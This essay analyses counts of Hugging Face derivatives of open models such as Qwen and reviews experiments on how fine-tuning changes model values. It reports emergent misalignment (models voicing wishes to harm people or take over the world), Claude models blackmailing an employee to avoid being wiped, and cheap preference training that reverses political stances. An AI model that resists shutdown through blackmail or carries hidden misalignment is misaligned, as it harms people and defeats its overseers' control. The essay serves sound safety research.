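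The rest may come from other sites. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* mentions that Alibaba also publishes Qwen on ModelScope, Alibaba's own model-sharing platform. Qwen's download figures show a similar gap. Alibaba reported over 3 billion downloads in six months, while the summer report put the figure at 2.05 billion. Alibaba also has a reason to prefer the bigger number because, as Rai notes, derivative counts have become one measure of influence in the AI race between the US and China.

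Hugging Face's lower figure may be too low. The summer report lists Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed and ready-to-tune copies of other makers' models, as the third-largest source of derivatives. This suggests that each derivative is credited to the repository its uploader names, without being traced back to the original model. A tuned version of Unsloth's copy of a Qwen model may therefore count toward Unsloth's total and not Qwen's.

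For the question of values, though, 151,448 is the most useful count to start from, because it has a stated source and Hugging Face has published some information about what it includes.

### Removing the format conversions

GGUF is a file format for running models on ordinary computers, usually with compressed weights. The summer report found 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, according to The AI Wire's news digest *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). If all of these are among the 151,448 derivatives, removing them leaves 122,917.

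That count is still too high, because GGUF is only one format. People also publish copies for Apple's MLX software and copies with weights stored at 8 bits, among others. Laufer and colleagues found that 13 of the 18 direct derivatives of IBM's Granite 3.1 were quantized copies and five were fine-tunes. This family is too small to establish a rate for the whole Hub, but quantized copies were also common on the page for Perplexity's R1 1776, where they made up about half the derivatives.

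The subtraction also removes some models that belong in the count. In late October, the 30 trending models on the Hub's front list included a Qwen3.8-27B derivative with 1.73 million downloads and both "Uncensored" and "GGUF" in its name. If its maker published the altered weights only in GGUF format, excluding all GGUF files omits this variant and all its downloads. A proper count would group each converted copy with the fine-tune it came from, which nobody can do from the published totals.

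Most conversions come from people with no connection to the original maker. Qwen's own team published 54 of the 28,531. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of redistribution using the weekly download history of 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025. According to Hugging Face's summary, companies' share of downloads fell from around 70% before 2022 to about 37% in 2025, while independent developers' share rose from 17% to 39%. Much of the independent developers' work is compressing, adapting and redistributing companies' models.

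These intermediaries influence which models people can run at home. Qwen in GGUF form was downloaded 39.6 million times a month, according to the summer report, nearly twice as often as Gemma and more than five times as often as Llama. But someone who compresses Qwen and uploads the result passes Alibaba's choices on to more users. As long as the compression is milder than the level at which Ferrara saw behaviour change, this adds files and users but no new values. So a growing share for independent developers doesn't show that models are drifting away from their makers' norms, and where the independents only repackage, it may mean that those norms are spreading.

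### Removing the models nobody downloads

The summer report found that 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. About 44,000 repositories, or 1.5%, accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. Hugging Face found in spring that the 200 most downloaded models accounted for 49.6% of downloads.

The most downloaded models on Hugging Face are mostly not chat models. One of them, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, is a small embedding model, which turns a sentence into a list of numbers so that a search engine can find similar sentences. People and programs downloaded it 1.55 billion times in the first seven months of 2026. Among models of known size, those with under a billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads, and those with over 100 billion account for 1%. Of the 25 most downloaded models, 13 date from 2022, none date from 2026, and only one is also among the 25 most liked.

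If Qwen derivatives follow the Hub-wide pattern, 14.4% of the remaining 122,917 have at least 200 downloads. That leaves about 17,700.

This step is uncertain because the spring report stated that about half of all models had fewer than 200 downloads, which would leave 61,000 instead. The two reports can't both be right if they use the same definition. Half of 2.4 million is 1.2 million models in spring, and 85.6% of 2.96 million is 2.5 million in summer. Lifetime downloads never fall, so the additional 1.3 million would all have to be new models, but the Hub gained only about 530,000. The summer figure is the better one to use because it is more precise and explicitly covers lifetime downloads.

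It is unknown whether Qwen derivatives follow the general pattern. They might get more downloads than average because Qwen is popular, or fewer because so many are new. Excluding GGUF files may well lower the average for the remaining derivatives, since those files are the copies that people with a laptop download.

Downloads also measure use only roughly. Hugging Face warns that automated systems inflate the figures for small models, for example when a company's test software fetches the same file every time it runs. Downloads can also understate use, because a company can download a model once and serve it to a million customers. Different studies also seem to count downloads differently. Longpre and colleagues analyzed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models over five years, while the summer report lists 1.55 billion for a single model in seven months. A threshold of 200 downloads mainly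 removes repositories that almost nobody but their maker has tried, and it can't distinguish a model with 50 regular users from one with 50,000.

### Removing the task models

The last step should remove fine-tunes that do a narrow job, such as extracting dates from invoices, without changing their base model's refusals and opinions. There are no published numbers for this step.

Hugging Face labels both maths tutors and politically retuned models as "fine-tunes", and its separate field for a model's general task, such as text generation, doesn't distinguish them either. Laufer and colleagues found about 191,000 recorded fine-tuning links among 1.86 million models in 2025, or only roughly one for every ten models, though many uploaders don't record where their model came from.

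A count of models trained with DPO would help answer the second question, whether cheap preference fine-tuning caused the growth, but Hugging Face's totals for derivatives don't separate DPO from supervised fine-tuning. Uploaders can tag a model "dpo", but a search for that tag would give a count that is hard to interpret. It would miss models whose makers never mention their method, and models that lost their refusals by some method other than preference training. It would also include models like Zephyr, whose makers used DPO for helpfulness and hardly changed its values, because the tag identifies the training method but not the kind of answers the training favored.

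So the final share has to be a guess. The table below carries the Qwen count through with two guesses that are far apart.

| Step | Qwen derivatives left | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| All derivatives | 151,448 | Uploaders named the base model correctly |
| Without GGUF conversions | 122,917 | All 28,531 conversions are in the total, and none is the only copy of a variant |
| With 200 or more downloads | 17,700 | Qwen derivatives follow the Hub-wide share |
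| If 1 in 2 is a variant | 8,850 | A guess |
| If 1 in 20 is a variant | 885 | A guess |

Changing the download threshold changes the result even more. The spring report's figure and the higher guess give about 31,000 variants, while keeping only the top 1.5% of repositories and using the lower guess gives 92. That range is too wide to count as an estimate, and the data don't support one for Qwen or for the Hub as a whole, where even the number of format conversions is missing for most families.

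If the summer report's download figures hold for Qwen, somewhere near 88% of its derivatives are either GGUF conversions or models that people have barely downloaded. Headline counts of 150,000 or 300,000 derivatives would then overstate the number of different value systems in use by a factor of at least eight, and probably much more.

Narrowing the count further would require testing the models. A researcher could draw 500 at random from the 17,700, put the same contested questions and borderline requests to each model and its base, and count how many differ from their base by more than chance would explain. If 50 did, the estimated share would be 10%, with a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points, which is precise enough to replace the guesses in the table. At the prices in the previous section, a university group could afford the chip time for a few hundred small models. Choosing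 questions broad enough to catch unexpected changes in values would be harder.

### The family-tree study

Laufer and colleagues instead compared models by their descriptions. They collected 1.25 million model cards, the pages where makers describe their work, and the structured metadata of 1.86 million models on the Hub, which lists each model's licence, languages, task and other tags. They then built family trees by linking each derivative to the base model its uploader had named. Most trees are shallow, with one popular model and many direct descendants, but some run to nearly 40 generations.

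To compare two models, they turned each description into a list of numbers, v, with one entry per term. An entry is higher if the term appears often in that description and rarely in others. The similarity of models i and j is then

$$\text{sim}(i,j)=\frac{v_i\cdot v_j}{\lVert v_i\rVert\,\lVert v_j\rVert}$$

which is 1 if both use the same terms in the same proportions and 0 if they share none. For this part of the study, they looked only at fine-tunes.

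Members of the same family were much more alike than random pairs, as one would expect. The surprise was that two models tuned from the same parent ("siblings") resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. Random changes would produce the reverse. Suppose a trait has two possible values and each child switches with probability m, independently of its siblings. A parent and child then agree with probability 1 − m, and two siblings agree when both keep the trait or both switch:

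$$P(\text{siblings agree})=(1-m)^2+m^2$$

Licences changed on about 15% of links between parent and child models. If a trait with two possible values changed that often, and independently in each child, a parent and child would agree 85% of the time and siblings only 74.5%. Siblings would agree more often than parent and child only if the trait changed on more than half of links, or if children of the same parent tended to change together. The finding that siblings are more alike than parent and child therefore points to frequent changes in the same direction.

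Suppose a parent model lists 20 languages and has a long, hand-written model card. Two people fine-tune it with the same software, which fills in the same tags, and both list only English. Their models' entries now look nearly identical to each other and unlike the parent's, even if one model writes legal summaries and the other writes love letters.

The study compares what people wrote about models, and none of its six similarity measures involves prompting a model. A copy of DeepSeek-R1 tuned to discuss Taiwan freely and another tuned on tax law could have almost the same metadata. Sibling models with similar descriptions may have very different values, so the result isn't evidence that fine-tuned models are converging or diverging in behaviour.

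Licence changes still matter for norms, because a licence is one of the few ways a maker can pass rules on to people it will never deal with. On the Hub, those rules tend to disappear within one or two generations of derivatives. The researchers found that licences usually become looser from parent to child. Across 320,065 links between parent and child, 84% of licence changes followed a single ordering of 20 licences, from mostly restrictive ones to open ones. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who passes the model on to include its terms and rules out some uses, such as sexual chatbots. When derivatives of Gemma models change licence, they most often switch to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such limits, and the switch may break the original terms.

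The list of languages also tends to shrink, from many for a base model to one or a few, usually English, for its fine-tunes. The study measures this change as the share of the combined list that the two models don't have in common. If a parent lists French, German and English and its child lists German, English and Italian, they share two of four languages, so the change is one half. A child that drops French from its list may still work well in French, since tuning on English text doesn't delete it. Its maker may never have checked how it answers in French.

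A derivative's model card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and around 30% of derivatives have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". This makes it harder for outsiders to count variants, because the makers' descriptions are often the only record of what they trained a model to do.

### Which base models people tune

A derivative that isn't a variant keeps its base model's values, so it matters a good deal which base models people choose. *The ATOM Report* (2026) tracks about 1,500 mainstream open language models by their downloads and by the number of derivatives that name them as a base. It found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025. By August 2026, Qwen had 2.6 times as many derivatives as all of Meta's models and 4.7 times as many as Llama. Google was second, with 82,506 derivatives.

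*The ATOM Report* notes that some American models remain relatively popular long after their release. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) found that people downloaded Llama 3.1 and 3.2 more than 500 million times in 2025, a year after Meta released them. The small Qwen2.5 models, also from 2024, had more than 750 million downloads.

The shift has gone further among the largest models. The summer report found that most models with over 100 billion parameters that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tunes, compressed copies, format conversions or hardware adaptations of Chinese ones. The chipmakers Nvidia and AMD each published more than 200 models, many of them to show how well a model runs on their chips. When AMD converts a Chinese model, the upload counts as American, but the model still refuses the same requests and handles political topics the same way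 as the original, unless someone has changed that behaviour.

If 150,000 repositories mostly pass on what Alibaba trained into Qwen, the effect on shared norms is closer to standardisation than to fragmentation, with one company setting the defaults for a large part of the open ecosystem. Nearly all makers share some of those defaults but not others, a distinction Naseh and colleagues drew for DeepSeek-R1. Counts of derivatives by base model are therefore a decent measure of whose values spread, but a very poor measure of how many new values appear.

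### Why the number keeps growing

Falling costs are one of several explanations for the growth. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists them alongside growing adoption, smaller performance gaps between open and closed models, and a wish for more control. Price changes in 2026 don't support cost as the main cause of recent growth. Chip rents and Tinker's training prices both rose for part of the year, yet the Hub went on adding about 2,500 models a day. However, people who pay a few dollars for a run may not notice a 10% increase, and the Hub would surely have far fewer fine-tunes if a run still cost thousands of dollars. Cheap tuning probably explains why so many people can fine-tune models at all, but much less of this year's rise in the total.

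New base models seem to matter more. Laufer and colleagues found that the ten largest families followed S-curves, growing slowly, then fast, then levelling off. Hugging Face cites work by Choksi and colleagues showing that active interest in an open model lasts about six weeks on average. Alibaba releases Qwen in many sizes and updates it often, so there is nearly always a new version to tune. According to the summer report, the steady daily rate is a sign that individual launches are not the only driver. That may be right, but a company that constantly launches models would also produce a steady rate.

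Frequent base-model releases also inflate the count without necessarily adding models with different values. Someone who tunes Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8 on the same 2,000 preference pairs, and publishes a full copy and a compressed copy of each, creates eight repositories that may all give the same answers on abortion.

Permissive licences make this legally simple. Of 178 Chinese models with over 20 billion parameters released this year, 59% use Apache 2.0 and 22% use MIT, both of which allow anyone to change, republish and sell the model. Among American models of that size, 29% use one of the two, 41% have custom terms and 30% state no licence. Permissive terms are a plausible reason to build on Qwen. Their effect on the total number of derivatives is less clear, because the family-tree study found many people relabelling restrictively licensed models as if the original terms didn't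 apply.

The clearest evidence comes from the libraries that models declare. Over the first seven months of 2026, the number of models on the Hub grew by 21.5%. The number declaring the library for GGUF files grew by 464%, compared with 148% for Apple's MLX and 16% for transformers, the standard library for training and running language models. Some of the GGUF increase may come from better labelling of existing files. Even so, the fastest growth was in formats that people mainly use to run models on their own machines, and converting a model to GGUF doesn't involve any training, including preference training.

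Uploading has also become easier. In September 2026, software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories on the Hub, according to 凤凰网. That figure includes datasets and Spaces (small web applications), so the share among models could be higher or lower. An agent can train, convert and publish a model without anyone deciding that it is needed. If this continues, the number of repositories will become a weaker indicator of how many people want an AI with different values.

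Interest in AI has also grown more broadly. The Open Source Initiative cites figures from Stanford's AI Index showing that AI-related projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, grew from one million in 2020 to over five million in late 2025. Most of those projects involve no fine-tuned model. A platform for sharing models would have grown a lot over those years even without DPO.

Cheap preference fine-tuning could account for a small share of all derivatives and still produce most of the variants with different values, because it is one of the easier ways to change what a model refuses or recommends. But the repository counts can't show whether it does, and the parts of the Hub that grew fastest in 2026 suggest other causes of growth.

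### What the Hub misses

The summer report cautions that activity on the Hub doesn't include private deployments or use through a company's interface. A bank that retunes Qwen for its own staff, or trains an adapter on a service such as Tinker, has no reason to publish the result. Some of these private models may have far more users than nearly any model in the public count. The count also leaves out models shared only on ModelScope or other sites, and it doesn't link a public model to its base model if the uploader left that field blank.

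The Hub also has no record of most system prompts. A company's instructions can change the answers millions of customers get from an unmodified model without adding to the derivative count, while a politically retuned model that 30 people have tried adds one.

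## Experiments on how far fine-tuning changes a model's values

Repository counts can't show what share of fine-tunes have different values from their base model, but researchers can test whether fine-tuning changes a model's values by training it themselves and asking it the same questions before and after. The results depend mostly on the training data. Standard preference data usually changes a model's stances little, but fewer than 10,000 pairs of opposing answers can turn a neutral model almost entirely for or against abortion. Training for a narrow job can also accidentally shift a model's politics or ethics, mainly in large models.

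### Stances learned from example answers

Bhatia and colleagues started from four pretrained models: Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion. They fine-tuned each on about 256,000 examples from WildChat or 47,000 from Alpaca, saved copies along the way, and put their 550 questions to the copies. The drift on a topic T is the change in the average probability of a stance s between two copies, t and t′:

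$$M_s(t,t')=v_{\theta,t'}(T)_s-v_{\theta,t}(T)_s$$

Fine-tuning on WildChat raised the smaller Llama's share of neutral responses on immigration by 0.38. Nearly all of that increase came in the first 9% of training. The researchers saved their first copy of the model at about that point, so the increase may have happened even sooner. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 0.01 and the supportive share by 0.15.

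The models had learned the slant of their training data. When the researchers rated the examples closest to their questions, 72% of those from WildChat were neutral and 67% of those from Alpaca were supportive. In a set of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62% of the replies avoided the question and 38% gave a balanced answer. Most of WildChat's neutrality therefore comes from how the OpenAI model that wrote the replies tends to respond. Training a model on WildChat to follow instructions also teaches it the OpenAI model's caution about politics.

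A team at Google DeepMind found something similar in a much larger model. They applied the usual supervised fine-tuning to a Gemini model that had only been pretrained, and the resulting model had most of the finished Gemini's safety-related traits without reinforcement learning. The result surprised them, and they warn against applying it to other model families.

### Preference pairs with opposite values

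Bhatia and colleagues then trained their models on two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, with about 61,000 pairs each. In most pairs, the two answers differed mainly in length, tone or style, so if both answers support immigration, for example, training on them barely changes the model's support for it.

The researchers call the resulting drift minimal, which slightly understates it. With UltraFeedback, DPO moved no stance on abortion, immigration or climate change by more than 0.13. But PPO, the older reinforcement-learning method, raised support for climate action by 0.20, and SimPO, a DPO variant that needs no reference model, raised it by 0.27, more than Alpaca's effect on immigration.

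To find out whether the data or the method was limiting the models, they had a larger Qwen model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a value and one opposing it. They trained one copy of each model with the supportive answers marked as better and another with the labels swapped, so both copies saw the same text.

A simple way to compare such a pair of models is to add up the differences between their stance probabilities and halve the total:

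$$d(\theta,\theta')=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{s}\big|v_\theta(T)_s-v_{\theta'}(T)_s\big|$$

Suppose one model's answers are 60% supportive, 30% neutral and 10% opposed, and another's are 20%, 60% and 20%. The distance is 0.4, because 40% of the first model's answers would have to change stance to produce the second model's mix. The distance ranges from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for models that never take the same stance. The table applies this measure to the drifts that Bhatia and colleagues published for the smaller Llama after WildChat training.

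| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| Climate change | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| Death penalty | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| Immigration | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.22 |

Starting from the same base model and the same set of text, DPO can produce two models that disagree almost completely about abortion. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on the preference pairs three times would cost about $4 at November's rental price for an H100, assuming answers of 500 tokens.

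The differences between methods are harder to interpret. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's weak effect to its penalty for moving away from the starting model, and SimPO's to a loss that stops changing the model once the better answer leads by a fixed margin. But they ran DPO at a learning rate 20 times higher than for the other two, following common practice for each method. A higher learning rate changes the weights more at each step, which could account for much of DPO's larger effect.

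PPO sometimes had a larger effect than DPO. On models first trained with Alpaca, PPO raised opposition to immigration by 0.37 when the opposing answers were marked as better, while DPO raised it by 0.26. However, the paper prints identical drifts for Llama and Qwen in this setup, so at least one of the two tables is probably wrong.

The starting model also matters. After the smaller Qwen was trained on WildChat, preference pairs favoring climate action raised its support by 0.37. When the researchers swapped the labels, support fell by the same amount, but opposition rose by only 0.08 and most of the change went to neutral answers. Fine-tuning can apparently move this model away from a position more easily than it can move it to the opposite one.

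Supervised fine-tuning therefore sets a model's values when people train models in the usual way, but preference training can change them too. Training on 9,453 deliberately opposed preference pairs changed the small Llama's answers on abortion more than training on 256,000 WildChat conversations changed its answers on immigration. Public preference data mostly leaves a model's stances unchanged, but the few tuners who write their own political pairs can reverse those stances.

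### Rozado's political models

In 2023, the researcher David Rozado used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to build three models with chosen political leanings, which he describes in *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024). He trained LeftWingGPT on 34,434 pieces of text (7.6 million tokens), RightWingGPT on 31,848 (6.8 million) and DepolarizingGPT, meant to be moderate, on 14,293 longer pieces (17.1 million). He generated some of the text by prompting GPT-3.5 to answer with the intended slant.

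Each model was trained on its data twice. On four political orientation tests, RightWingGPT moved right, LeftWingGPT moved left, and DepolarizingGPT moved closer to the centre. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on RightWingGPT's data twice would cost about $6 at Tinker's late-2026 price.

Models taking political orientation tests only pick from set answers, so a model might learn to choose the right ones without changing in any other way. Rozado checked this later, in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), by asking models for policy recommendations for the United States and having another model label them as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. Ordinary chat models mostly wrote left-leaning recommendations. Rozado's left-wing and right-wing models mostly wrote recommendations that matched their intended politics, so the tuning had changed their longer writing too.

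*PoliTune* (2024) used a method closer to the opposed pairs of Bhatia and colleagues. For each partisan post, Llama 3 wrote an instruction that the post could answer, then an alternative answer in line with the other American party. This method requires partisan posts and a free model, but no human labellers.

### Political change from unpolitical data

In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) showed with GPT-4.1 that 200 pieces of text can be enough to change a model's values by accident, whereas Rozado needed about 30,000 to do it on purpose. They had Claude write right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to 200 economics questions, in dry academic prose that mentioned no parties or politicians, and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set. All the data passed OpenAI's checks for harmful training material.

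The researchers then asked about subjects the training had not covered, such as criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1, with higher scores further left. The right-leaning economics model moved 0.19 to the right on average, and the left-leaning one moved 0.17 to the left. Even the model trained on balanced answers ended up to the right of the original. The right-leaning and left-leaning models solved school maths problems as well as before, so a standard capability test would not have detected the shift.

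The training sets that imitate ordinary business use are more relevant to the Hub. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on fifty workplace answers in the style of a human-resources consultant, which tended to explain individual complaints in terms of wider systems, moved it 0.15 to the left, 90% of the effect of the left-leaning economics data. Sixty-two answers on subjects such as pricing and portfolio allocation had about three quarters of the effect of the academic versions, in either direction.

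Fine-tuning made some answers extreme. On 85 leading questions designed to draw out hard-right views, the original model scored 0.09 for extremity and the right-leaning economics model scored 0.28. A model trained on 100 questions about music, with answers that favoured country, scored 0.65. Few users will ask questions like these, but the result shows that a harmless-looking dataset can make a model's political answers much more extreme.

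Graham and colleagues suggest that the model infers what kind of person would write the training answers and then responds as that person on other subjects, but they didn't test this directly. The training also slightly shifted the models' choices between literal directions. When asked whether to turn left or right, or to stir clockwise or anticlockwise, the right-trained models chose the "right-hand" option 54 or 55% of the time, the left-trained models about 40%, and the original model 47%. At least some of the effect may therefore be a shallow association between words.

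When the researchers put five of the training examples in GPT-4.1's system prompt instead of fine-tuning the model, its answers about economics shifted nearly as much, but its answers on other subjects shifted much less. Written personas changed the model's tone strongly and its underlying politics less consistently. This qualifies Bućan and colleagues' finding that personas determined nearly everything about a model's questionnaire answers, because their personas spelled out the politics that the questions asked about.

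These results weaken the assumption that a fine-tune for a narrow job keeps its base model's values. But GPT-4.1 is a large closed model, and a tuner with one rented chip would use something closer to Google's open-weight Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters. When Graham and colleagues trained adapters for that model, the right-leaning data moved it by only 0.04 and the left-leaning data by 0.09. Mixing in an equal amount of general assistant data halved the left-leaning effect in GPT-4.1 and removed most of the right-leaning one. The low guess for Qwen, that 1 fine-tune in 20 is a variant, looks more plausible for small models trained on mixed data than for large ones trained on a single topic.

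### Emergent misalignment

In the best-known case of accidental change, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o in 2025 on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had security holes and no warning to the user. The model's answers to questions unrelated to code then included wishes to harm people or take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

How often it happens depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the widely cited rate of 20% comes from eight questions picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions that Betley and colleagues, who picked those eight, had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

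Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained separate copies of each model on insecure and secure code to subtract whatever damage fine-tuning does regardless of the data. They ran this comparison twice for the open models, with different random settings. They had the models complete 240 neutral sentences, three times each. When completing a sentence about being betrayed by a trusted person, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship after training on secure code, and about tracking the person down with a gun after training on insecure code.

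GPT-4o became misaligned again, by 13 percentage points on these sentences and 23 on a test of deception. Of the 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned both times. Three others did once, and seven never did. Those two were among the largest models, each with over 200 billion parameters.

Training data other than insecure code can also misalign models, including smaller ones. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in areas such as health, law and car maintenance. Wrong advice in every area produced more misalignment than insecure code did, and subtly wrong advice produced slightly more than obvious nonsense. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that bad medical advice, risky financial tips and recommendations of extreme sports also misaligned Qwen, Llama and Gemma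 models, even with a rank-1 adapter, the smallest possible. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues in which medical data made Qwen3-32B misaligned about 42% of the time and the 8-billion-parameter version 0 to 9% of the time.

These results are reasonably consistent if the effect depends on both the model's size and the subject of the training data. Training on insecure code mostly affects very large models, while training on harmful advice in plain language also affects medium-sized ones. Almost nobody sets out to train on bad medical advice, but someone who fine-tunes a model on unchecked answers from the web could do so by accident.

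Stopping training early can also often prevent the misalignment, because a model usually learns its task before its other behaviour changes. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40, and its other behaviour was still no worse than that of the copy trained on secure code. Stopping early avoided misalignment in all seven runs where it had appeared, and in five of them the model kept at least 90% of what it had learned. But this works only if whoever fine-tunes the model saves copies during training and tests each one for behaviour outside the task, which people on a small budget are the least likely to do.

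Unlike a model whose refusals have been removed, a misaligned model of this kind can still refuse directly harmful requests. A tester who only checks refusals would therefore miss it.

### How alike different models are

These experiments show how much training can make models differ. Jiang and colleagues argued in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) that models from different makers start out strikingly similar. In their best-known example, they asked many models for a metaphor about time, and the answers appeared to fall into two groups. They saw this similarity as a long-term threat to human creativity and concluded that it had to be remedied through training.

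That evidence now looks weaker. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, labelled each answer by what it compared time to, tried several ways of grouping the answers, and didn't find the two groups. They also object to the baseline, because Jiang and colleagues compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts. Any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe, whoever wrote them. Some similarity remains under a stricter baseline, and changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind exists.

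The debate has limited relevance to variants, because two models can use the same metaphor for time and still give opposite advice about abortion. A similarity score based on wording might even be high for the two Llama copies trained on swapped labels, since they learned from the same text.

There is better evidence that particular traits pass between models through shared data. Fine-tuning on WildChat made both Llama and Qwen models more neutral, although they come from rival companies. The team at Google DeepMind tried to remove three unwanted traits that Gemini had picked up in supervised fine-tuning: negative emotion, confusion about dates, and a tendency to blackmail in a contrived test. Deleting the examples that displayed a trait often did surprisingly little to remove it. Graham and colleagues avoided using GPT-4.1 to write the data for GPT-4.1 because a trait can pass between closely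 related models through text that never mentions it. So when thousands of tuners generate their data with the same few models, their fine-tunes may share habits that none of the tuners chose.

The base model also affects how a model behaves after fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity on a set of questions before narrow training to partly predict how well-behaved its answers to them would be afterward. Models fine-tuned from the same base may therefore tend to go wrong on the same questions, even when their developers work independently.

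But models fine-tuned on the same data can end up with different values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on different documents describing how an AI should behave, then gave them all the same alignment fine-tuning. The models adopted different values depending on which documents they had been trained on. Similarly, someone who fine-tunes Qwen and Llama on the same preference pairs could get two models that agree on the subjects in the pairs and differ on others.

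### Whether trained values carry over to new situations

Changing a model's answers in conversation doesn't guarantee that the change will carry over when the model works as an agent, doing a task on its own with tools such as email. Anthropic found this in tests that put a model in a fictional company with a goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In one test, the model is about to be wiped and has found emails proving that the employee responsible for wiping it is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, without tools.

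They tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved across three such tests.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the model also explaining its ethics | 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
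| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Showing the model good behaviour in situations nearly identical to the test helped surprisingly little. Including the reasons for the behaviour helped far more. The most efficient dataset consisted of conversations in which a person asks for advice and the model answers thoughtfully, with no agents involved. The model trained on it also did better than the others on a broader automated audit. Training on near-copies of the test had improved the test scores without making the model safer elsewhere.

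The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Claude rewrote every answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should act and why, and without that step the rate was 19%. Three million tokens is a small dataset, so cost alone wouldn't stop an outsider from using the same method to instill their own values. They would need a clear account of those values and a capable model that wouldn't refuse to write the answers.

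In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefit survived later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested a related method, training a model on documents about misaligned AI. The effects tended to disappear once the model had been trained to reason, and they didn't carry over to realistic chat and agent tests. Documents about well-behaved AI gave much the same scores. The two experiments used different methods, models and tests, so their results don't strictly contradict each other, but together they suggest that documents alone are an unreliable way to set values.

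A Google DeepMind team trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents and example conversations to give it a set of chosen traits. The conversations were effective, and the model showed the traits even in situations unlike those in its training. This is encouraging for people who fine-tune models, since they mostly use example conversations.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic has far more resources than anyone publishing on the Hub, so if Claude has this problem, a variant made from 2,000 preference pairs may have new values in chat but its base model's values when it is connected to a mailbox.

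### Weak points in the measurements

A variant has to differ from its base model by more than chance would produce, and that threshold depends on how many answers a tester collects. Bhatia and colleagues collected 250 answers per topic from each model, asking 50 questions five times each. If the answers were independent, the share taking a given stance would differ by no more than about 0.09 between two runs of the same model, 19 times out of 20. The true margin is probably smaller, because both runs use the same questions. PPO's increase of 0.08 in opposition to immigration is within the 0.09 margin, while DPO's increase of 0.46 is far outside it.

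The choice of questions affects the result more. Graham and colleagues tested their economics models on OpinionsQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from public opinion surveys. The partisan score moved only from 0.05 to 0.01 for the right-leaning model and to 0.07 for the left-leaning one, even though the same models' written answers had shifted clearly on many subjects. The models did show the shift on two-option questions that the researchers wrote themselves, so the multiple-choice format wasn't the problem. A standard survey may cover too few of the things that changed.

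Judge models also make errors. Bhatia and colleagues agreed with GPT-4o's ratings in 92% of a sample of 100, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same label 93% of the time. That is reassuring for most topics, but one result looks suspicious. After DPO on pairs that favoured opposition to racism, the smaller Llama's answers were rated as supporting racism more often, by 0.18. A likely explanation is that GPT-4o, which had to decide whether an answer "supports" the topic of racism, sometimes counted answers that supported fighting it. Several judges can also agree because they share a political slant, as Graham and colleagues acknowledge.

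Small changes in wording can make a model appear to have different values. After the training on constitution documents, Kutasov and colleagues got different answers when they asked the model what Claude believes than when they asked "what do you think". The model also misbehaved more often in the agent tests when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. Renaming a model, as companies usually do with their products, might therefore, even without any change to its weights, lose some of the effect of the maker's safety training.

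Some changes appear only in particular settings. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested versions of GPT-4o trained on different shares of insecure code. The models gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions more often when the prompt contained a code template, and an average over all questions could hide this misalignment. The usual remedies, such as diluting the bad data, can leave a model that passes a standard test but gives misaligned answers when a programmer uses it.

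A serious comparison of two models would therefore need open-ended questions on many subjects, several wordings of each, a few settings and at least some agent tasks. Agent tasks are the most expensive because each needs a simulated workplace and a long run. Reading a model's reasoning helps explain why it acted as it did, but Lindsey warns that this evidence is getting less reliable as newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

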